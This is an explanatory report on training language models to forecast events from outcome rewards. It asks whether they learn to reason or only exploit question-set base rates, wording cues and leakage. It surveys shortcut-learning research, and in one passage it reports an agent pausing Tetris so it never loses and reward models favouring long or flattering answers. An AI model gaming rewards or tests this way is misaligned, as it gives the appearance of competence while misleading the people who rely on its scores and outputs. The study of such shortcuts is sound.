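# Do models trained on outcomes learn to reason about events, or only the base rates of their training questions?

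## Training a model on how events turned out

Forecasting an event means estimating its probability before anyone knows how it will turn out, such as a 15% chance that two countries sign a ceasefire by March. Since about 2025, several companies and university groups have used reinforcement learning to train large language models to forecast. The model attempts each question many times, and the training procedure makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The questions are about events that have already happened but that the model has never read about, and the reward depends only on how the model's final answer compares with what happened. In this report, "outcome training" means training of this kind.

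Training a model on how events turned out is appealing partly because nobody has to grade the answers. As Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues put it in *Future-as-Label* (2026), "time creates free supervision". It is harder to tell what the model learns, because learning about the world and learning about the training questions can both raise its score.

### From question to reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical question as an example: would the Trump administration officially announce, before 1 March 2026, that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods?

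People write many such questions for prediction markets, where traders bet on the answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 from one of these markets, Polymarket, for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Software can also write them. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues froze a news archive at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about events due to be settled later, using nothing published after that date. A similar pipeline produced the tariff question.

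A usable question also needs precise criteria for settling it. Another question in the same dataset is about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. Only a written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments counts, so informal understandings and one-sided pauses do not. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), includes a settling criterion in its definition of the forecasting task, along with the question, a date for settling it, and the information available before the forecast.

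That last item depends on the evidence cut-off, which for the tariff question was 15 January 2026. The model receives news published on or before that day. Some studies supply the news as headlines or short summaries. In others, such as *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model searches for news itself, and filters try to remove anything published after the cut-off. The model then writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. One such attempt, including the reasoning, is called a rollout.

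The question is then resolved, meaning that its answer is officially settled. A White House executive order of 6 February, *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), ended an extra 25% duty on Indian goods from the next day. The law firm Thompson Hine, in *President Trump Lowers IEEPA Based Tariffs on India* (2026), put the overall rate at 25% afterwards, down from 50%, with a further cut to 18% promised. Turtel and colleagues do not report how their question resolved. Yes seems the natural answer, since the 50% rate had ended, though one could object that half of it remained. In their set-up, a separate resolver decides the answer from later news without seeing the forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver was another language model, and the team discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence. Some errors still get through. Paleka, Goel and colleagues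 (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated resolver.

Last, the model receives a reward based on its forecast and the outcome. If the answer was Yes, a forecast of 60% earns more than a forecast of 20%. Nothing else about the rollout affects the reward, apart from small penalties for garbled output in some studies. Many questions of the form "will X happen before this date?" resolve No because nothing changes before the deadline, which is called a status-quo resolution. The tariff question resolved Yes, although on 15 January the easy guess would have been that the tariffs would stay the same for another six weeks.

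### Why past events can stand in for future ones

A language model learns about the world from text collected up to some date, its knowledge cut-off. That text doesn't include the outcomes of later events, so trainers who know those outcomes can use the events to teach the model to forecast. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that its developer had released on 28 July 2025, and set every forecast date between 1 August 2025 and the end of February 2026.

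They went by the release date, which is safer than the stated knowledge cut-off because a published model whose weights stay fixed cannot contain news from after its publication. Developers state cut-offs as a service to users, and the dates are not exact. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since the press had discussed a November visit beforehand.

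The model learns a little about what happened from each scored question, so its ignorance of events gradually fades during training. Turtel and colleagues (2025) therefore showed it each question only once, in chronological order. They report that repeating questions led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect memorised future events.

Researchers also use past events to test models. In a backtest, they limit a forecaster to what it could have known at some past date and ask it about events that have since been settled. Testing on future events instead can mean waiting months or years for the outcomes. The weakness of a backtest is leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model through the question, the evidence or the way someone selected the questions. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018 and got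 prominent pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The leak came from the search engine's ranking, which reflected later events, rather than from any single page. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that most claims of bots matching the best human forecasters rest on backtests, and that live tests with large samples had not reliably reproduced those results.

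### Scoring a probability

Most studies use one of two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

(p − y)²

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better.

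The Brier score and the log score treat confident mistakes differently. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The log score is −4.6, and it would fall without limit as the forecast approached 100%. Trainers who use the log score therefore clip the probabilities. Turtel and colleagues kept them between 0.001 and 0.999, which made the worst possible log score about −6.9. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score and suspected that this was because the score is bounded. Trainers turn a Brier score into a reward by flipping its sign or subtracting it from 1.

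Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. (They are in fact strictly proper: any other report does worse.) For the Brier score this takes two lines. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

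q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Squaring is essential because it removes any reason to misreport a belief. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, someone who believed in a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering 30% but only 0.30 for answering 0%.

Properness is convenient for training because, as Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) note in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, the score needs only outcomes, not the true probability. But properness is relative to what the forecaster knows. For Ye and colleagues, the optimal report is the best probability given the evidence the model has gathered, which may be far from the best probability given everything in print. If a forecaster has learned only the overall share of Yes answers, its optimal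 report is that share, and a proper score rewards it for reporting that.

### The score of a forecaster that reads nothing

Imagine a forecaster that gives the same probability c to every question. Call it a constant forecaster, and call the share of questions that resolve Yes the Yes rate, b. A share b of the questions costs it (1 − c)² each, and the remaining 1 − b costs it c² each, so its Brier score is

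b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c² = (c − b)² + b(1 − b)

This is the earlier expression with b in place of q. The score is lowest when c = b, where it equals b(1 − b).

In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% of the 965 questions resolved Yes. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on any set. One that always answers 28.5% scores 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204, on this set, an improvement of 0.046 without reading the questions. This doesn't require knowing the test answers, because a forecaster that always answers 27.0%, the Yes rate in the training set, also scores 0.204 on the test.

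MacKay (2025) calls b(1 − b) "the score to beat" in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction to these scores. It depends on the question set. If one question in ten resolves Yes, the constant forecaster gets 0.09, which would be an exceptionally good score on questions that split evenly. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret unless the Yes rate is also reported.

Few studies report the score from giving every question the same probability, but Mantic did. It used a rescaled log score on which answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering 18.8% every time, the Yes rate in the previous quarter's tournament, scored 22.3. Mantic's model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after, both well above that baseline. These scores alone don't show what the training added, because a model can be good at telling likely events from unlikely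 ones but give probabilities that are too high overall. Training could then improve its score just by lowering them all.

The model trained by Afifi and colleagues scored 0.254 on 265 held-out Polymarket questions, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. All five did worse than the baseline of answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the team had removed any that traders considered nearly settled, and the models could not see the market's price. Still, outscoring other models does not show that the trained model can foresee events.

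The Yes rate is easy to confuse with a reference-class base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in the world, whatever questions anyone has asked about them. For the tariff question, the base rate might be how often an American administration drops a tariff on a major trading partner within six weeks. Finding that out requires some history, whereas the answer key alone is enough to find that 27% of the training questions resolved Yes.

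The Yes rate depends on how the questions are worded. If every question were reversed, so that it read "will the tariffs still be in force on 1 March?", a Yes rate of 27% would become 73%, but the history of tariffs would not change. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question for each cardinal asking whether he will become pope. The Yes rate is 1%. If the questions covered only five front-runners, including the eventual pope, the rate would be 20% for the same conclave and the same result.

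It can be impossible to tell from a single forecast whether a model has reasoned about the event or learned only the base rate of its training questions. For example, a model might give a tariff a 27% chance of lapsing by a certain date because most of its training questions resolved No, or because it inferred that tariffs of this sort seldom lapse so quickly. The reward is the same in both cases.

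### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, three forecasters might answer the same ten questions, four of which resolve Yes.

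| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Informed | 60% on five questions, of which three resolve Yes; 20% on the other five, of which one does | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| Timid | 55% on the four that resolve Yes; 45% on the six that resolve No | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.203 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts with similar probabilities. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half, so blind guessing gets 0.5. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. The timid forecaster ranks every event that happened above every event that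 did not, but its probabilities stay so close to 50% that events it calls 55% likely happen every time. Its Brier score is almost the same as the informed forecaster's, so this single average hides the differences between them.

Good calibration is weak evidence of insight. In the conclave, a forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues compare this with a forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is clearly more useful but worse calibrated. It does have the better Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

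A model whose calibration error falls during training may therefore have learned little more than how high its probabilities should be on average. Discrimination is harder to improve, and a forecaster that gives every question the same probability has none. But a model can improve its discrimination without understanding events. If questions with distant deadlines resolve Yes more often than questions with close ones, the model can rank them by deadline alone.

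### How the reward changes the model

Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question the model produces several rollouts. Because a language model's writing is partly random, their reasoning and final probabilities differ. On the tariff question, four rollouts might end at 10%, 15%, 30% and 45%. The training procedure scores each rollout against the same outcome and compares its score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that the text of above-average rollouts becomes slightly more likely in future and the text of below-average ones slightly less likely.

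If the tariffs end in time, the rollouts that gave 30% and 45% score above the group's average and the procedure reinforces them, while if the tariffs stay, it reinforces those that gave 10% and 15%. Comparing each score with the group's average removes some of the luck, because an easy question raises all the scores. The original method also divides by the spread of the scores in the group. Turtel's, Ye's and Mantic's teams all dropped this step because it can distort the probabilities or the size of the signal. The comparison of scoring rules used eight rollouts per question, and *Future-as-Label* used four.

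The adjustment applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning, but the score depends only on the final number. A rollout with a careful analysis of the trade talks gets the same credit as one with only a remark that such talks usually fail, if both end in a forecast of 12%.

### Shortcuts

A model trained this way may learn what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in one dataset but not in the wider task the dataset stands for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned very little about pneumonia itself.

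Forecasting closely parallels the hospital case, with the question set corresponding to the hospital and the Yes rate to the prevalence. The problem is also hard to catch in both cases. A shortcut works as well on held-out data from the same source as it did in training, so only data that differ systematically from the training data can expose it. A test set from the same pipeline as the training set, with a Yes rate of 28.5% against 27.0%, does not differ in this way.

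Afifi and colleagues print a rollout that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has learned to reason about events or has only learned base rates. Their trained model had to judge, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. It started from what it called a historical base rate and put the chance at 15%. Its searches returned information about his withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and an article from August 2024 about the coming American election. The leak filter blocked both pages it tried to open. The model found no sign of a change in policy in this material, all of it nearly two years old or older, and submitted 20%. The question resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.04. The forecast could reflect sound reasoning, since an old enmity and a short deadline are good reasons for a low number, but a model that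 habitually answered 20% whenever its searches found nothing useful would have received the same score.

A model that scores better after outcome training may have become better at working out from evidence what is likely to happen. It may instead have learned patterns in its training questions, such as how often the answer is Yes, which phrasings and deadlines go with No, and how safe it is to assume that nothing will change. Most likely it has done some of each. It is then unclear how much of each it has done, and whether relying on those patterns is a defect, since good human forecasters also start from base rates. The answer depends on what the reward strengthens, how much of the improvement remains after subtracting what the model could gain by giving every question the same probability, and whether the improvement holds when the questions, the evidence or the proportion of Yes answers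 changes.

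## The view that trained forecasters learn the question set

Sceptics expect a model trained on outcomes to learn mostly about its training questions, including how people chose them. For about a decade, researchers have found neural networks relying on cues specific to their datasets in other tasks, and forecasting questions contain similar cues. There is less evidence that trained forecasters rely on them.

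### Classifiers that saw half the problem

Natural language inference is a standard test of whether a system understands language. The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). SNLI, a dataset from Stanford, contains about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Seeing only the hypothesis should barely help a system guess the answer, because "a man is sleeping" is true of some photographs and false of others.

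In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

The crowd workers developed habits. To contradict a caption quickly, they said the people in it were sleeping, or used "nobody" or "no". To write something true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose worked example included animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

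Gururangan's team then tested three strong systems that read both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but 93.4% on the pairs the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The team concluded that such systems rely heavily on these cues. That seems fair, although the 72.7% score also means that the best system usually overrode the cues where they had misled the simple classifier.

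In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six, their classifier clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it reached 86.6%, higher than the best published result from any system that had read both sentences (80.6%). On the other four, it learned only to predict the most common label. The gains over this baseline were largest where people had been asked to write the hypotheses, as they had for SNLI.

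The counterpart in forecasting is a question-only test, in which researchers train a weak classifier on the text of the questions, without any news, to see how well the wording predicts the answer. Software now writes many forecasting questions, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the labels from the hypotheses alone when language models write the inference datasets. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI dataset, perhaps because the models write in similar ways. If the same is true of forecasting questions, testing a forecaster on questions written by a different language model than the one that wrote its training questions would be a weaker check than it appears.

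### Answer frequencies that change between training and test

In visual question answering, a system sees a picture and answers a question about it. By 2017 several studies had found that such systems often just gave the most common answer to that type of question, such as "2" for "how many" and "white" for "what color". To measure this, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their opening words and their answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. The resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), had the same kinds of picture in both sets but different common answers. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set.

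All the systems tested did much worse. The accuracy of a widely used one fell from 52% to 25%, and that of the winner of a 2016 competition fell from 60% to 36%. A model given only the questions, without the pictures, fell from 43% to 16%. Some drop is reasonable, because anyone who can't make out a picture will guess the usual answer. The yes-or-no questions are more telling, because the widely used system fell from 69% to 38% on them. A system that had simply failed to understand the pictures would have got about half of them right, so this one had to be following the answer frequencies in its training questions.

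VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a method had overcome the problem, but it was easy to exploit. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that the answer frequencies in its test set were roughly the reverse of those in training. They wrote a program that ignored the picture, read only the first few words of the question, and picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions, while the best published method they compared scored 73%. The same program scored 55% on questions with the original frequencies. Many developers had also tuned their methods on the test set, so even those who never meant to exploit the reversal could have done so.

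The same could happen in forecasting if developers tuned their models on questions reworded so that Yes becomes No. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both the old and new frequencies, and varying more than one thing.

### Rules that are usually right

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen guessed that inference systems might have learned to declare an entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Among the MultiNLI training pairs where the premise does contain every word, this rule is right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times, an accuracy of 89%.

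They then built a test, HANS, around sentences for which the rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. HANS has 30,000 examples covering this rule and two narrower versions of it, and the rules give the wrong answer on half of them. Four systems trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on examples where the rules were right. Where the rules were wrong, most of the systems' scores were under 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. The strongest system, BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test and 0% on HANS pairs that swapped subject and object. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did equally well whether the rules were right or wrong.

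BERT probably had the grammar it needed, since earlier work had shown that it could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues blame the training data, which did too little to make it use that grammar. When they added 30,000 examples resembling those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, most of the systems did very well on it. The improvement didn't always extend to new cases. After one round of training with added examples, BERT scored 0% on a kind of passive sentence that had been left out of them. The right answer for these sentences was entailment, and BERT apparently failed because entailment was the wrong answer for every passive in the added examples.

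The 89% figure has a close parallel in forecasting. If one question in ten resolves Yes, the rule "nothing will change" is right 90% of the time. A model may be able to reason about events and still learn in training to follow that rule by default.

Geirhos and colleagues give a general account of shortcuts that covers such cases, and they illustrate it with a toy example. A network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It could have used shape, size or position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

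Geirhos and colleagues also propose that researchers should not credit a network with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut would explain its results. They adapted this principle from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out in 1903 for the study of animals. The sceptical view of outcome training applies it to forecasting. Shortcut learning also occurs in systems other than classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues mention an agent that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes reward models that favour long or flattering answers.

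### A cue in the data need not be a cue in use

Later work weakened the inference, which many readers had drawn from the 2018 results, that full systems ignore the premise. A classifier that does well without the premise shows only that a full system could ignore it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing examples that a simple model had got right, mostly ones where the wording of one sentence, the hypothesis, gave the label away. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the context, or premise, so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walked the ox through a green field, and in the edited one the ox carried her across the Sahara. A system that used only the hypothesis would give the old label and be wrong.

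Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 such edits and tried them on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which had been trained on the original data with all its give-away wordings. It got 75% to 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% on the eighth, which turned a neutral pair into an entailment. They concluded that a high score from partial input is a warning but not proof. They also cite work showing that a low score doesn't rule out other shortcuts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and found that reliance on partial input depends on the task and the dataset.

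These results are compatible with HANS, because a system can use the premise most of the time and still follow a bad rule in cases where training never corrected it. Forecasting research therefore has to establish both whether the question sets contain usable cues and whether trained models use them. Most of the published evidence concerns the first question.

### How question writing fixes the Yes rate

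A question usually resolves No if the status quo holds, because people mostly ask whether something will change, such as whether a minister will resign or a bill will pass. But some questions resolve Yes if nothing changes. For example, ForecastBench, a public benchmark, includes a template for questions about whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date.

The writer also chooses the deadline. Suppose an event has a 4% chance of happening in any given week. A question that allows one week will resolve Yes 4% of the time, and one that allows thirteen weeks will do so 41% of the time (1 − 0.96¹³). Short-deadline and long-deadline questions about the same events can therefore have very different Yes rates.

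*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a paper on forecasting agents, shows how far the rate varies by source. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives these figures for two samples from ForecastBench:

| Source | Questions in each sample | Yes rate, sample A | Yes rate, sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 67 and 59 | 13% | 8% |
| Manifold | 18 and 26 | 22% | 15% |
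| Metaculus | 10 and 10 | 10% | 20% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 5 and 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Data series | 100 and 100 | 44% | 41% |

The first four sources are sites where people forecast events. Their samples are too small to rank them against one another, since one more Yes on Metaculus would raise its rate by ten points. The gap between the four sites and the data series is much larger. Across the four sites, 14 of 100 questions in sample A and 11 of 100 in sample B resolved Yes. Data series questions mostly ask whether a share price, a temperature or a count of violent incidents will be higher on a later date than it is now, and for many such quantities the odds are close to even. A few templates set a much higher threshold, such as ten times the usual number of incidents, which lowers the rate of Yes answers.

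A model could exploit this gap without any knowledge of events. Suppose it learned only to recognize data-series questions, which is easy because their wording follows fixed templates. It would answer 42.5% to those and 12.5% to everything else. Its Brier score over both samples, counting each question once, would be 0.177, compared with 0.199 for the best constant forecast. Its AUC would be 0.69, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This discrimination would look like insight into events to anyone who did not break the results down by source.

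### Questions written after the event

A question set can also lean the other way, toward "yes" answers. Some researchers have language models write questions that news reports answer, then backdate the questions to before the reports. News is mostly about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues note that newspapers report school closures in Nevada but seldom report that schools in Washington stayed open.

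Paleka and colleagues closely examined one such dataset, which Dai, Teehan and Ren published in 2025. One of its questions was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Another was whether an apple juice recall would grow to cover several brands and exactly 133,500 cases. Both resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset consists of questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they say this is a subjective judgement.

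A sensible forecaster relying only on knowledge of the world would put the chance of a body in that trash can close to zero, but one who also knew that the question was written from a news report would say Yes. A model rewarded on many such questions would learn to treat odd, precise detail as a sign that the event took place, which would make its forecasts worse on questions written before the outcome was known.

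To even out the answers, dataset builders can add copies of their questions, altered to resolve No, as Dai's team and Paleka's own earlier work did. But the questions remain too specific, and the copies don't cover subjects that the original set missed. If a company closes early in 2025, newspapers soon stop mentioning it, so a dataset built from later news will probably not ask about its revenue that autumn, although a forecaster in 2024 might have wanted to know. The *Future-as-Label* pipeline avoids writing questions from their answers by using a frozen archive, and other teams screen their training questions for leaked answers.

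### When the choice of questions gives the answer away

Even a question written in advance can reveal its answer if researchers keep only questions that have been settled. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a backtest in 2025 includes the question, it has already been settled, and by then the answer could only be No. A forecaster can work this out from the date of the test, without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

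A question's inclusion in a dataset of settled questions can reveal that its answer is Yes. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) included the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" among questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. The answer had to be Yes, because a No could not have been confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had settled early in this way and could be answered without forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025), built from questions settled by August 2024, the figure was at least 10%.

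These shares are small, but so are many of the differences researchers report. If a forecaster would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20 on such questions, getting them exactly right improves its overall score by about 0.008 in Halawi's dataset and 0.02 in Tao's. In the comparison by Afifi and colleagues, which used different questions, the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002. Researchers can fix this by keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, but that leaves fewer questions.

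A human reader has to work out the trick with the dates, but a model can learn it from rewards during training. If the training questions with distant deadlines all resolved Yes, because only a Yes could settle them early, rollouts that gave those questions high probabilities would have received higher rewards. The model would then have learned to give higher probabilities to events with more distant deadlines. It could have learned the same rule by reasoning about time, since an event is more likely to happen within thirteen weeks than within one. Its results on held-out questions from the same collection would not show which way it had learned the rule.

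Logical leakage is separate from the more familiar worry that a model has read about the outcome. Whether it has is also hard to tell from scores. The usual check compares a model's results before and after its knowledge cut-off, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that four of five leading models failed this check on questions they could not have memorised. They failed because models know more about periods close to their cut-off.

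Questions from the same period can also depend on the same events. Many political questions about 2025 depended on who had won the 2024 American election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which one hidden coin toss decides whether every later coin has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. A forecaster who always gives heads a 50% chance can expect a log score of −0.69 per coin. A forecaster who bets on the first case and always says two-thirds can expect −0.64 if the bet is right and −0.87 if it is wrong.

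They worry that in a contest between many forecasters, one who gambles and gets lucky will beat one who gives honest probabilities. Training could produce the same pattern of forecasts without luck. A model rewarded on outcomes from 2025 can learn how an underlying event that affected many of them turned out, and it will then do well on other questions from 2025. What it has learned is true of the world, unlike a quirk of question wording, but may stop being true at the next election.

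### A question-only test for forecasting

Paleka and colleagues also ran the question-only test on forecasting questions. They used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, too early to have read about any of the outcomes. They trained it on the text of earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always answering Yes or always answering No would be right half the time. For Dai's dataset, they used questions with four options.

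| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | DeBERTa's accuracy | Share of the distance from guessing to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's dataset, four options | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| The same pipeline rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Metaculus, Yes or No | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| Manifold, Yes or No | 50% | 59% | 18% |

(The main text of the paper describes the 80% result as coming from yes-or-no questions. The appendix, which sets out the method, gives four options.)

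A small model with no news and no knowledge of the period could answer 80% of the questions in that dataset correctly, so another model's high score on them is weak evidence that it can forecast. Rebuilding the pipeline with more care reduced the small model's accuracy considerably, to 55%, but that is still more than twice what guessing would get. The questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people wrote about events that had not yet happened, contained much less information about their answers.

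Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that correcting these faults would lower anyone's reported results. They claim that forecasters could have exploited the shortcuts, and that this makes the results hard to trust. A fault that helps every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged, although some models may exploit it more than others. Paleka's team also ran the test on benchmarks, not on the questions that Turtel's, Ye's or Mantic's teams used for outcome training. Those questions came from other sources and pipelines, so we can't assume the test's results apply to them.

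### What a score of 55% to 59% could mean

The results for Metaculus and Manifold matter most for the sceptical case, because their questions resemble the ones people want forecasts on. They are also the hardest to interpret, because Paleka and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for them. A result of 55% would be two standard errors above chance with 400 test questions, but only one with 100, which could easily be luck.

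Accuracy also isn't enough to determine how much the cues improve a proper score. If DeBERTa were equally confident about every Manifold question, being right 59% of the time would lower its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.242. If it instead answered 18% of the questions correctly with certainty and guessed at the rest with 50% confidence, it would also be right 59% of the time, but its score would be 0.205. DeBERTa is also a weak model by current standards, and the much larger models that researchers now train to forecast could probably extract more information from the same wording.

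The bigger difficulty is that some of this accuracy may be legitimate. Paleka and colleagues believe that DeBERTa found only easy shortcuts, but unlike Gururangan's team with SNLI, they don't report which words it relied on, so readers can't check. In language inference, success from the hypothesis alone is suspicious because the answer is supposed to depend on the premise. But the wording of a forecasting question can be a legitimate basis for a forecast. Anyone can give a low probability to an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 next year without reading the news. Balancing the answers removes the advantage of knowing the overall Yes rate, but some kinds of event are still rarer than others, and a classifier trained on thousands of settled questions may learn some of these differences.

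Poliak and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a system that succeeds on partial input might be using background knowledge about the world, which could be defensible, or irregularities in the data, which would be less so. Their test couldn't show which the system was using, and neither can the test on forecasting questions.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that partly separates what a model learns from a question set from what it already knew. A language model answers questions about images and videos without seeing them, once without further training and once after training on part of the test set's questions and answers. It is scored only on the part held back. On VSI-Bench, which uses fixed templates to ask about space and distance, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On MMMU, which requires a lot of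 background knowledge, the score barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.6%. Yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Success without images therefore came mainly from patterns in the question set on VSI-Bench and from the model's existing knowledge on MMMU.

The same comparison would be easy to run on Metaculus or Manifold questions, using a current language model without access to news. A high score before training would suggest prior knowledge, and a large gain afterwards would show that the model had learned something from the question set, but not what it had learned. The model might have learned that bills seldom pass within a month, which is true wherever the question appears, or that one site's users like to ask about bills that have no chance of passing.

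Training a model on one site's questions and testing it on another's would help to separate what it learned about bills from what it learned about the habits of one site's users, since only the former should carry over. But the questions on both sites are mostly about whether something will change before a deadline, so a model that had learned to expect No on such questions would also pass the test. Whether that counts as an artefact depends on how much a good forecaster should rely on the status quo.

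## The view that outcome rewards teach forecasting

People who train forecasters on outcomes argue that the reward depends on what happened, such as whether a tariff lapsed, and that no argument can change it. In many other kinds of training, a person or another language model grades the answers, and a fluent argument can earn a high grade without being right. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues contrast their method with training on a judge model's grades. Such a judge has only the information the forecaster had and may pass on its own biases, while the model that settles their questions has later news.

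A single outcome is still a poor guide to a probability. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and training then pushes the model towards higher forecasts for events of that kind. Under the Brier score, the push on a forecast p is proportional to y − p, where y is 1 or 0. Averaged over many such events with true chance q, it is proportional to

q − p

The luck cancels out, leaving a pull towards the true chance that stops once the forecast gets there.

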